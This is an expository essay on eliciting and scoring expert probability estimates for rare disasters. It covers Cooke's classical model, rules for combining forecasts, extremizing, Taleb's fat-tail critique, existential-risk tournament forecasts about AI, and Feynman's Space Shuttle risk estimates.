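Roger Cooke developed the best-known version of this idea in the late 1980s and called it the classical model. Analysts have since used it on subjects as different as melting ice sheets and invasive carp. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the procedure in detail.

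The organisers write seed questions from the experts' own field and ask them alongside the real questions. For each question, the expert estimates an unknown quantity by giving three values. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below her 5% point, an even chance of being above or below her 50% point, and a 5% chance of being above her 95% point. The outer two points make a 90% range.

The three points divide the scale into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Write *p* for these expected shares and *s* for the actual shares among *M* seed questions. The gap between them is

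*I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

summed over the four intervals. For a calibrated expert, 2*MI* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve that gives the probability of a gap of any size arising by luck. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. Scores below 0.05 usually count as poor, and Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 fell below that line.

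An expert can get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes an interval wide enough to cover every expert's range and, for a seed question, the true answer. If *r* is the share of that interval between two neighbouring points, the information score is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*). The score is zero for an expert who spreads her probability evenly over the interval and rises as her points bunch together.

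An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her average information score. If her calibration score is below a cut-off, her weight is zero. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions. They then use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the real questions.

### Two engineers and ten seed questions

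Suppose ten seed questions all ask for percentages, such as the share of a region's dams that needed a gate repaired last year. Two engineers each give the same answers every time. Both put their middle point at 50%, but the first puts her outer points at 30% and 70%, and the second puts his at 40% and 60%. (Real experts would vary their answers, but repeating them keeps the arithmetic short.) One true value is below 30%, two are between 30% and 40%, and two are between 40% and 50%. The five values above 50% mirror these. The information scores below use an interval from 0% to 100%.

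| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% points | 30%, 50%, 70% | 40%, 50%, 60% |
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| 2*MI* | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| Weight with no cut-off | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

The second engineer's answers are twice as informative, but six of the ten true values fell outside his ranges, when about one would have if he were well calibrated. His poor calibration gives him a low weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores do.

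If he had missed only four values, two at each end, his calibration score would have been 0.10 and his weight about 20%. He would have passed the cut-off, although a perfectly calibrated expert would miss four or more only about one time in 80. The chi-square curve is a rough guide when there are so few questions. Early advice was to use eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. They also warn against reading much into the difference between two good scores. An expert with counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1 scores only 0.39, which can happen just because four of her middle points were exactly right.

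### Whether the weights help on new questions

An expert who did well on the seed questions may have been lucky. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with 4 to 21 experts each. Performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one study when they were tested on the same seed questions used to set them. For a fairer comparison, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. With 40 earlier studies added, and on a broader index that used splits of every size, they did better in 54 of 73.

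Winning here means having a higher product of calibration and information. Compared with equal weighting, performance weighting doubled the information score by giving narrower ranges, but its calibration score on new questions was only about three-quarters as high. For many decisions the narrower ranges are worthwhile, but someone who wants to know how often floods will exceed the 95% point may prefer the wider ones. The calibration test in each split was also weak, since 20% of ten questions is only two.

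Earlier results were mixed. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke object that this test is biased. In their example, one expert puts the chance of heads at 80%, another puts it at 20%, and the coin lands heads exactly half the time. The two deserve equal weight, for a combined forecast of 50%. Removing one tail leaves an extra head in the record, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The test then scores that forecast on the missing tail. The objection is sound, but Hanea and colleagues note that advocates of the classical model have carried out most of the validation studies.

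Weighting also seems to improve single best guesses. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), taking the median of the performance-weighted distribution improved predictions by 58% compared with averaging the experts' own medians. Taking the median of the equally weighted distribution improved them by 29%, half as much, without testing anyone.

All these results are for quantities, and the evidence for yes-or-no events is thinner. When Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to a group of top forecasters in the IARPA tournament in 2013–14, the group's Brier score improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

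### Discussion between rounds

Hanea and colleagues also studied whether discussion improves forecasts. Over four years, 150 participants used the IDEA protocol, in which people answer privately, discuss the question, and then answer privately again. Between them they answered 155 tournament questions, though nobody answered more than 96. Most had better Brier scores after the discussion, and their ranges were narrower on average. No comparison group answered twice without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the question a second time. Participants who posted more comments and sources also had better scores, but perhaps keen forecasters both post more and forecast more accurately.

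Discussion did much less in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that superforecasters and specialists argued for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. Questions in the IARPA tournament usually resolved within a year, and a participant could often settle a disagreement by posting a news report, which nobody can do for a risk spread over the rest of the century.

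Discussion can also make experts' judgments worse. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) warns that junior experts may defer to senior ones, and that a group seeking consensus tends to become overconfident. In IDEA, experts give their second answers privately, which guards against some of these problems.

### How the combination rule decides a tail probability

The rule for combining experts' answers matters little in the middle of the scale. For forecasts of 50%, 60% and 70%, the mean and the median are both 60%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is 59%. When probabilities are very low, the rule can matter more than the experts do, as when five experts put the chance of a disaster at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%.

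| Rule | Combined estimate | If the highest answer were 20% | If the lowest answer were 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.16% |

If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $222 million using the mean, $10 million using the median and about $6 million using the geometric mean.

The mean suits someone who thinks that one of the five experts is correct but has no idea which. It depends mostly on the highest estimate, and here the expert who said 10% contributes 2 of the 2.2 percentage points. The median suits someone who thinks that experts are as likely to be too high as too low, but it doesn't reflect how far apart their answers are. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks that all five are estimating the same number and that their errors multiply it, so that an answer ten times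 too high is as likely as one ten times too low. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. Averaging log-odds, as the Good Judgment Project did, gives almost the same result as the geometric mean for small probabilities.

This choice still has to be made when experts are weighted by performance. The classical model uses a weighted mean, so if the expert who said 10% has a weight of 60%, the combined estimate is at least 6%. If he falls below the cut-off and the other four experts are weighted equally, the combined estimate drops to 0.28%.

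Colson and Cooke explain that averaging the experts' 5% points, then their 50% points, then their 95% points amounts to taking the harmonic mean of their probability densities, which favours low values even more than the geometric mean does. The harmonic mean of the five estimates above would be 0.0005%. The combined distributions produced by this averaging failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies. Every rule is open to criticism, and *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* cites a proof that no fixed formula can meet two reasonable standards of consistency at once.

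When experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, the experts probably disagree about how the disaster could happen. In that case, the mean is a better way to combine their estimates than a rule that treats the differences as noise. Anyone who publishes the combined number should also publish the five individual answers.

### Pushing averages toward 0% or 100%

The Good Judgment Project raised the odds of its combined forecasts to a power, which is called extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that this helps because random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean toward 50%. If the evidence supports 99%, for example, a forecaster can be at most 1 point too high but up to 99 points too low.

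Their other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and so gives a more cautious forecast. Suppose four people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that would justify 60%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5. The average of the four forecasts is 60%, but someone who had all four pieces would have odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and should say 84%.

Baron and colleagues fitted the power to 80 questions from the tournament's first year. For forecasters who rated themselves relatively expert on a question, the best power was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median. The best powers for the other forecasters were higher, at 3.08 and 2.34, presumably because these forecasters thought they were missing more information. Extremizing the self-rated experts' mean improved its Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148.

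For rare events, extremizing should push the average forecast away from the base rate rather than from 50%, which requires knowing the base rate. Suppose a kind of accident happens in 1% of years, and four engineers each find a separate warning sign that doubles the odds this year. Each engineer says about 2%. Together the signs multiply the odds by 16, so the right answer is about 14%. But extremizing the average of 2% with a power of 2.43 gives less than 0.01%, or about 1 in 13,000. Because the formula pushes away from 50%, it lowers the forecast even though all four engineers found evidence that an accident was more likely than usual.

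The fitted powers are also unreliable for very small probabilities, because IARPA tried to avoid questions that looked nearly settled and errors in very small forecasts barely change the Brier score. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, built a more elaborate model from 2,365 people's forecasts on 166 tournament questions, but it too measures a group's over- or underconfidence as a multiple of log-odds, with 50% as the neutral point. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best power was below 1, which moves an average toward 50%. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, an online post, raises the simpler objection that the power is one more number for the analyst to choose. For the five experts above, a power of 1.78 would turn the median of 0.1% into about 1 in 218,000.

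### Scoring people on forecasts of other forecasts

Forecasters can't be tested against results when a question won't resolve for decades. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, splitting them into two separate groups, and paying each person according to how close she comes to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, she can best predict their median by estimating the truth herself.

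The weakness is that forecasters would also win if they all gave the same lazy answer. They could all write zero, for example, when asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Karger, Monrad and colleagues show that this stops working if the forecasters know that at least one of them will do the work in good faith and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same figure.

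In a test of the method, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group took part in a lottery. The two kinds of prize worked about equally well. In standard deviations of the control group's scores, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for matching the panel and −0.34 for the lottery.

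The participants also gave 5% and 95% points, but we can learn little about these from the experiment. The researchers scored each point by its squared distance from the outcome, which rewards people for placing all their points close together, whether or not the outcome falls outside the 5% to 95% range 10% of the time.

Rare risks are harder for the method to handle. A forecaster who alone knows about a dangerous flaw earns more by leaving it out of the forecast, because the other group won't have allowed for it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding something, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument applies to a fact in an obscure article, but not to one that only one person can know.

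*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends such scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This error is only weak evidence that they misjudged the risk itself.

### Testing for events at 1 in 1,000

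The main objection to using seed questions for rare disasters is that they test a different skill. An expert who gives good 90% ranges for river levels has not shown that she can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities vary together, which matters when several safeguards could fail at once. Kelly and Mandel's intelligence analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges but underconfident on true-or-false questions.

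Even the outer points may not match their stated probabilities. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes an exercise in which people on a training course planned a taxi journey. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure the journey would not exceed, and others a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups said about 90 minutes on average. A test of 95% points can't show whether such people could produce a 99.9% point.

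Testing experts on rare events would take too many seed questions. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that separating skill from luck takes about 100 ordinary questions. Suppose two experts forecast 100 unrelated events that each have a 1% chance. One says 1% every time and the other says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the expert who said 0.1% gets the better score despite being ten times too low.

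Defenders of testing can reply that many small probabilities are really rates, and that experts can give ranges for rates. An organiser could ask how many of 100,000 pumps will fail in a year and use the known failure rates of similar parts as seed questions. An AI company's internal records might supply similar seed questions. The accuracy of the ranges then directly affects the estimate of a small probability. Suppose an engineer's 5%, 50% and 95% points are 1, 10 and 100 failures, and her uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The chance that a particular pump fails is the average of the rates she considers possible, which is about 27 in 100,000, not 10. Seed questions can show whether she is overconfident, which matters because if her outer points should have been 0.1 and 1,000, the chance is about 500 in 100,000.

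The reply works for pumps and anything else that exists in large numbers, but not for an event that can happen only once, because such an event has no underlying rate to estimate. Hanea and colleagues concede that a range around the probability of a unique event has no clear meaning that could be tested. For such events, a seed test is more useful for ruling out experts than for choosing among those who pass. If an expert's 90% ranges miss the true value six times in ten, there is good reason to doubt their estimate that an event has a 0.1% chance, but an expert who passes could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

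## The case against relying on elicited tail probabilities

Some critics conclude from these limits that nobody should base an important decision on an expert's estimate of a tail probability. The best known is Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about extreme events. His main opponent is Philip Tetlock, whose team won the IARPA tournaments.

### Losses with no typical size

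CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts, retells Taleb's story of a trader who says the market will probably rise but has bet that it will fall. His forecast and his bet may both be right. If the market has an 80% chance of rising by 1% and a 20% chance of falling by 10%, its average change is a loss of 1.2%, so someone who bet on the more likely outcome would win four times out of five but lose money on average.

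*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) applies this reasoning to pandemics. Pandemic deaths are fat-tailed, meaning the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls only slowly as the toll rises. For large tolls, the chance of more than *x* deaths shrinks in proportion to 1/*x*ᵃ, where *a* is the tail index. A toll ten times as large is a thousand times less likely if *a* is 3, but only about three times less likely if *a* is 0.5. Taleb and his co-authors cite an estimate of *a* below 1 for pandemics.

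Write *P*(*x*) for the chance that the loss exceeds *x*. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the expected loss from events above a threshold *K* as

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*,

where the integral runs from *K* upwards. The product *K* × *P*(*K*) treats every disaster as if it only just passed the threshold, and the integral adds the harm from worse ones.

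Suppose everyone correctly puts the chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people next year at 1%. Multiplying 1% by a million gives 10,000 expected deaths. The table gives the full expected deaths, which account for tolls above a million, for three tail indexes, with the toll capped at 8 billion, roughly the world's population.

| Tail index | Chance of more than 10 million deaths | Average toll, if it passes 1 million | Expected deaths |
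|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001% | 1.5 million | 15,000 |
| 1.13 | 0.07% | 6.3 million | 63,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 178 million | 1.8 million |

Even with a perfect answer to the yes-or-no question, the expected loss could vary by a factor of about 120. Without the limit, the expected loss in the last row would be infinite.

Errors in the probability can also grow when a planner turns it into a quantity. Suppose she wants enough hospital beds for a toll that has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded. If she gets the probabilities wrong by a factor of ten, the toll she plans for will be wrong by a factor of about 2 when the tail index is 3, but by a factor of 100 when it is 0.5.

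Taleb and his co-authors call the use of tournaments to assess tail risks a "masquerade". A probability lies between 0 and 1, so no single forecast can dominate a long Brier record, and skill becomes visible after about a hundred questions. Estimating the average of a fat-tailed loss takes far more data. With a tail index of 1.13, it takes about 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations would for a normal distribution. A forecaster can therefore build an excellent tournament record that doesn't show whether she understands extremes.

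Taleb and colleagues conclude that being good at predicting the probability provides no information about the loss. This is overstated, because for a given tail index the expected loss is proportional to the probability, so a tenfold error in the probability causes a tenfold error in the expected loss. But they are right that the probability and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. If the chance of more than a million deaths falls from 1% to 0.5%, while the average toll in such cases rises from 2 million to 10 million, the expected loss rises from 20,000 to 50,000 deaths.

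Taleb prefers extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a curve to the largest events on record and extends it to larger ones. The Dutch use it to design dykes for extreme sea levels. But the method needs a record of past extremes and assumes that future ones will follow the same curve. Taleb and colleagues themselves note that growing global travel has made historical gaps between pandemics a poor guide to present risk. For a new technology, there may be no large losses to fit, so choosing the curve would also require expert judgment.

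This argument is also weaker when a harm has only one possible size, as with human extinction, because the expected loss is then the probability multiplied by a fixed amount. The more serious problem with forecasts of extinction is that nobody can check them.

### The number of cases needed

If an event has a chance *p* of happening in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

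(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an event has not occurred in 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3%. It takes about 3,000 cases without an event to support the claim that a risk is at most 0.1%, and about 3 million to support a claim of at most 1 in a million.

Even a true claim can fail this test. If the actual risk is 0.01%, there is still a 26% chance of at least one event in 3,000 cases. One event would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 4,700 cases in total, with no further events.

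Global disasters don't provide the thousands of cases needed to test very low probabilities. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Even if the 81 years since then count as independent cases, they support only the claim that the risk is below about 3.7% a year. Supporting the claim that it is below 0.1% a year would take three thousand years without nuclear use. Setting out the sceptics' view in *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that no one will ever know how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war.

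A good theory can justify a lower probability than the record of past events alone. The online essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives asteroids as an example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relationship between size and frequency lets them estimate how often a very large one should occur. The essay argues that nothing comparable exists for human extinction caused by AI, because the main unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it.

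The theory could also be wrong. Suppose an engineer calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her analysis contains a serious mistake. If it does, the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, almost all of it from the possible mistake. The essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that this kind of uncertainty often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks.

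The essay also argues that track records cannot reveal who exaggerates small risks. It compares two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The essay estimates that they would need about a hundred million questions under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

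These figures are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Even then, 99% of the questions wouldn't help compare the forecasters, who disagree only about events with a chance below 1%. An organiser who asked only about such events would need roughly a thousand questions, which is a lot but possible for lightning deaths or machine failures.

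A harder problem is whether skill on those questions carries over to others. The essay points out that an excellent record of predicting elections would not be reason enough to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. A thousand forecasts of machine failures would be better evidence of skill at estimating tail probabilities than any number of election forecasts, but they would still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting a kind of disaster that has never happened.

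### Forecasts of catastrophe by 2100

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put these doubts to a practical test. Some of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median forecasts. Those for AI come from the essay, and the others come from 80,000 Hours' interview with Ezra Karger.

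| Event, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) | 8 |

The ratio between the two groups' estimates rises as the event becomes less likely. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Karger warns that nobody knows how to elicit such low probabilities, and the institute's experiment with percentages and odds showed how much the public's answers can change between the two formats.

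Months of argument and rewards for persuasion barely narrowed the gap. The organisers then ran a smaller study with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group at 0.1%. At least one group is wrong by a factor of about 16 or more, whatever the true probability is.

Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on this study, and Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the best one they found could be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, within the next thousand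 years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about when AI might cause a disaster. That makes the disagreement easier to understand, but it doesn't help a government that has to choose between 25% and 0.1% for this century. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters may have limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

### The olympiad forecast and other early results

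By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

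The forecasters' most striking mistake was about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

A single miss like this is compatible with perfect calibration. If a forecaster gives 2.3% to each of 38 unrelated outcomes and every probability is correct, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them will happen. But the miss is some evidence about which group understood AI better, since the experts had given the result almost four times the probability.

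AI models also scored higher than most participants expected on three written tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' numbers about 1 in 500. But the outcomes had a common cause, which was that AI was improving faster than people expected. If they were so closely linked that they would all happen together, the joint chance could be as high as the chance of olympiad gold alone. The results were therefore between 4 and 65 times as likely under the experts' view of AI progress as under the superforecasters', depending on how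 closely the outcomes were linked.

This is good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI, but poor evidence about their other small probabilities. Both groups expected too much change in climate technology. Their median forecasts for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Raising every small probability would have improved the forecasts about AI and probably worsened others.

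The results also don't show whose forecasts of extinction are better. The institute found no significant link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Misjudging how soon a machine will solve olympiad problems doesn't mean a person is wrong about whether such machines will kill anyone.

The next set of questions resolves in 2030, so it provides no evidence yet. One question is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine; otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

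### Precaution without a number

People who distrust tail probabilities still have to decide what to do about disasters. For threats to survival that can spread through a whole system, Taleb and his co-authors would demand evidence that something is harmless before allowing it. They limit this rule to a narrow class of risks because they accept that some alarms are frivolous. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) also reserves precaution for a precisely defined class, which includes a new virus, because each infection causes others, but not a dangerous road, because one crash rarely causes another.

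Tetlock and colleagues reply that precaution depends on an implicit probability, because someone has to separate serious threats from frivolous ones. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening story about genetically modified crops could block them. Taleb's test does some of this sorting, based on how a harm would spread, but a person applying it still has to judge how likely it is that the harm could spread that way.

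These judgments don't always have to be numerical. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Orri Stefánsson distinguishes between cases where people know the probability of a catastrophe, can only compare it with other probabilities, or know only that the catastrophe could happen. He puts extinction caused by AI in the last group and doubts that it is prudent to rely on experts' guesses at exact figures. In *Better decision making tools for an uncertain world*, a profile by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, he warns that precise estimates of such risks can give a false sense of security.

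Decision-makers sometimes need to know only which option makes a disaster less likely, not the probability under each option. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) gives the example of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. A government might have good reason to think that this would make a climate catastrophe less likely without being able to say by how much.

Comparisons don't help if they are too coarse for the decision. In Morris's example, people cannot tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%. Suppose their government ignores any risk of extinction below 0.0001%. It won't know whether to ignore a risk that could be either size. If, to be cautious, it treats all risks of 0.000001% as 0.001%, it overstates them a thousandfold. A thousand unrelated technologies that each carry the smaller risk have a combined risk of about 0.001%, but the government would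 act as if it were 1%.

A precautionary rule could drop the probability cut-off and always choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe, considering other benefits only to break ties. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson tests this rule on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Before it started up in 2008, a few critics claimed that it could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They were almost certainly wrong, but under this rule any chance that they were right would have been enough to stop the project, whatever its benefits.

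A cut-off avoids this result but creates other difficulties. If the estimated risk is just below the cut-off, one more dissenting professor could push it just above, and officials would have to abandon the project even though the risk had hardly changed. Small risks can also add up. If the cut-off is 1 in a million, a regulator could approve a thousand chemicals that each carry a risk of 1 in 2 million, and accept a total risk of about 1 in 2,000 without ever deciding to.

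A government that ignores small differences between risks, rather than small risks themselves, can end up with circular preferences. Suppose it ignores differences below 0.001 percentage points. Plan B is more profitable than plan A and adds 0.0006 points of risk, so the government prefers B to A. Plan C is more profitable than B and adds another 0.0006 points, so it prefers C to B. But C carries 0.0012 points more risk than A, which is above the threshold, so it prefers A to C.

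Stefánsson's results show that people who cannot distinguish very small risks have the same difficulty whether they follow a precautionary rule or calculate an expected loss. The results do not show that precaution is a mistake, since some of its defenders may be willing to give up the conditions it violates.

### What would divide the two sides

Tetlock and his co-authors concede that nobody had tested whether the methods that worked on IARPA's mid-range questions would work on tail risks. They also see sound statistical reasons to expect the gains to fall towards zero as events become rarer, though they say neither side knows how quickly. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which Tetlock co-wrote, describes forecasting tournaments as misaligned with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk.

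Their reply gives a hypothetical example, based on tournament data, in which superforecasters who raise an alarm for half of all real threats also raise one for 16% of false threats, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. If only one threat in a thousand is real, superforecasters will raise about 320 false alarms for each real threat they catch, and ordinary forecasters about 620. This is a large improvement, but a government that acted on every alarm from the superforecasters would still nearly always be acting on a false one.

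The two sides also disagree about whether better probabilities are useful. Taleb's side asks what difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock's side asks what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. A tenfold increase in a tail probability could justify expensive preparations that a change from 15% to 17% would not, so the usefulness of better tail probabilities depends on whether forecasters can detect such increases.

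With enough questions, researchers could test whether forecasters can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. If forecasters gave 1% to 3,000 independent events and 0.1% to another 3,000, about 30 of the first set and 3 of the second should happen. If about 30 happened in each set, the forecasters would have failed to separate the likelier events from the less likely ones, and the sceptics would be right about probabilities below 1%. If the counts matched the forecasts, and the same people could repeat this on unfamiliar subjects, it would be good evidence that forecasting skill extends to small risks.

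Taleb's point about the size of losses would still hold even with that result. To answer it, forecasters would have to give probabilities for several thresholds. If a forecaster put the chance of a pandemic killing more than a million people at 1%, and the chance of its killing more than 10 million at 0.3%, her answers would imply a tail index of about 0.52 and an average toll, beyond the first million, of roughly 150 million. If she had said 0.1% for the higher threshold, the average would be about 10 million. A threefold error in one answer would therefore change the expected loss fifteenfold.

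For floods and epidemics, researchers could test whether curves drawn from forecasters' answers or curves fitted by extreme value theory better predict later losses. Tetlock and his co-authors have invited extreme value theorists to join their studies of existential risk, either as forecasters or to set the level of acceptable risk. Collaboration has not gone well so far. Taleb declined to join the IARPA tournaments, and he and Tetlock disagree about what their joint 2013 paper said. Tetlock says it recognised that their approaches were complementary, while Taleb says it meant the exact opposite.

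Such a comparison could not test a forecast of extinction. But some of the evidence already exists for smaller disasters, because engineers have kept records of failures in large numbers of similar parts.

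## What happened when engineers estimated failures of their own systems

Engineers have often estimated how likely their own machines are to fail disastrously, and some of those machines have now run long enough to check the estimates. The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors are especially useful cases because people working on each estimated the probability of a rare disaster before one happened.

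### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

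Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's three main engines would make a mission fail.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The managers gave the lowest estimate, but the manufacturer's own engineers gave the next lowest, about 1/33 of the Marshall engineers' estimate.

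Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and 3 in the second. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission ran each engine for about 500 seconds, which meant at least one surprise per 500 engine flights. He concluded that nobody could justify a figure below 1 in 500 per mission, even before adding known faults that engineers had not fixed.

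NASA never lost a shuttle because of its main engines, but that doesn't show which group was right. If the risk had been 1% per flight, the chance of no such loss in the shuttle's 135 flights would still have been 26%.

There was more evidence for the boosters. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 per rocket was fairer for a mature design, which gives about 1 in 25 for a shuttle with two boosters. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

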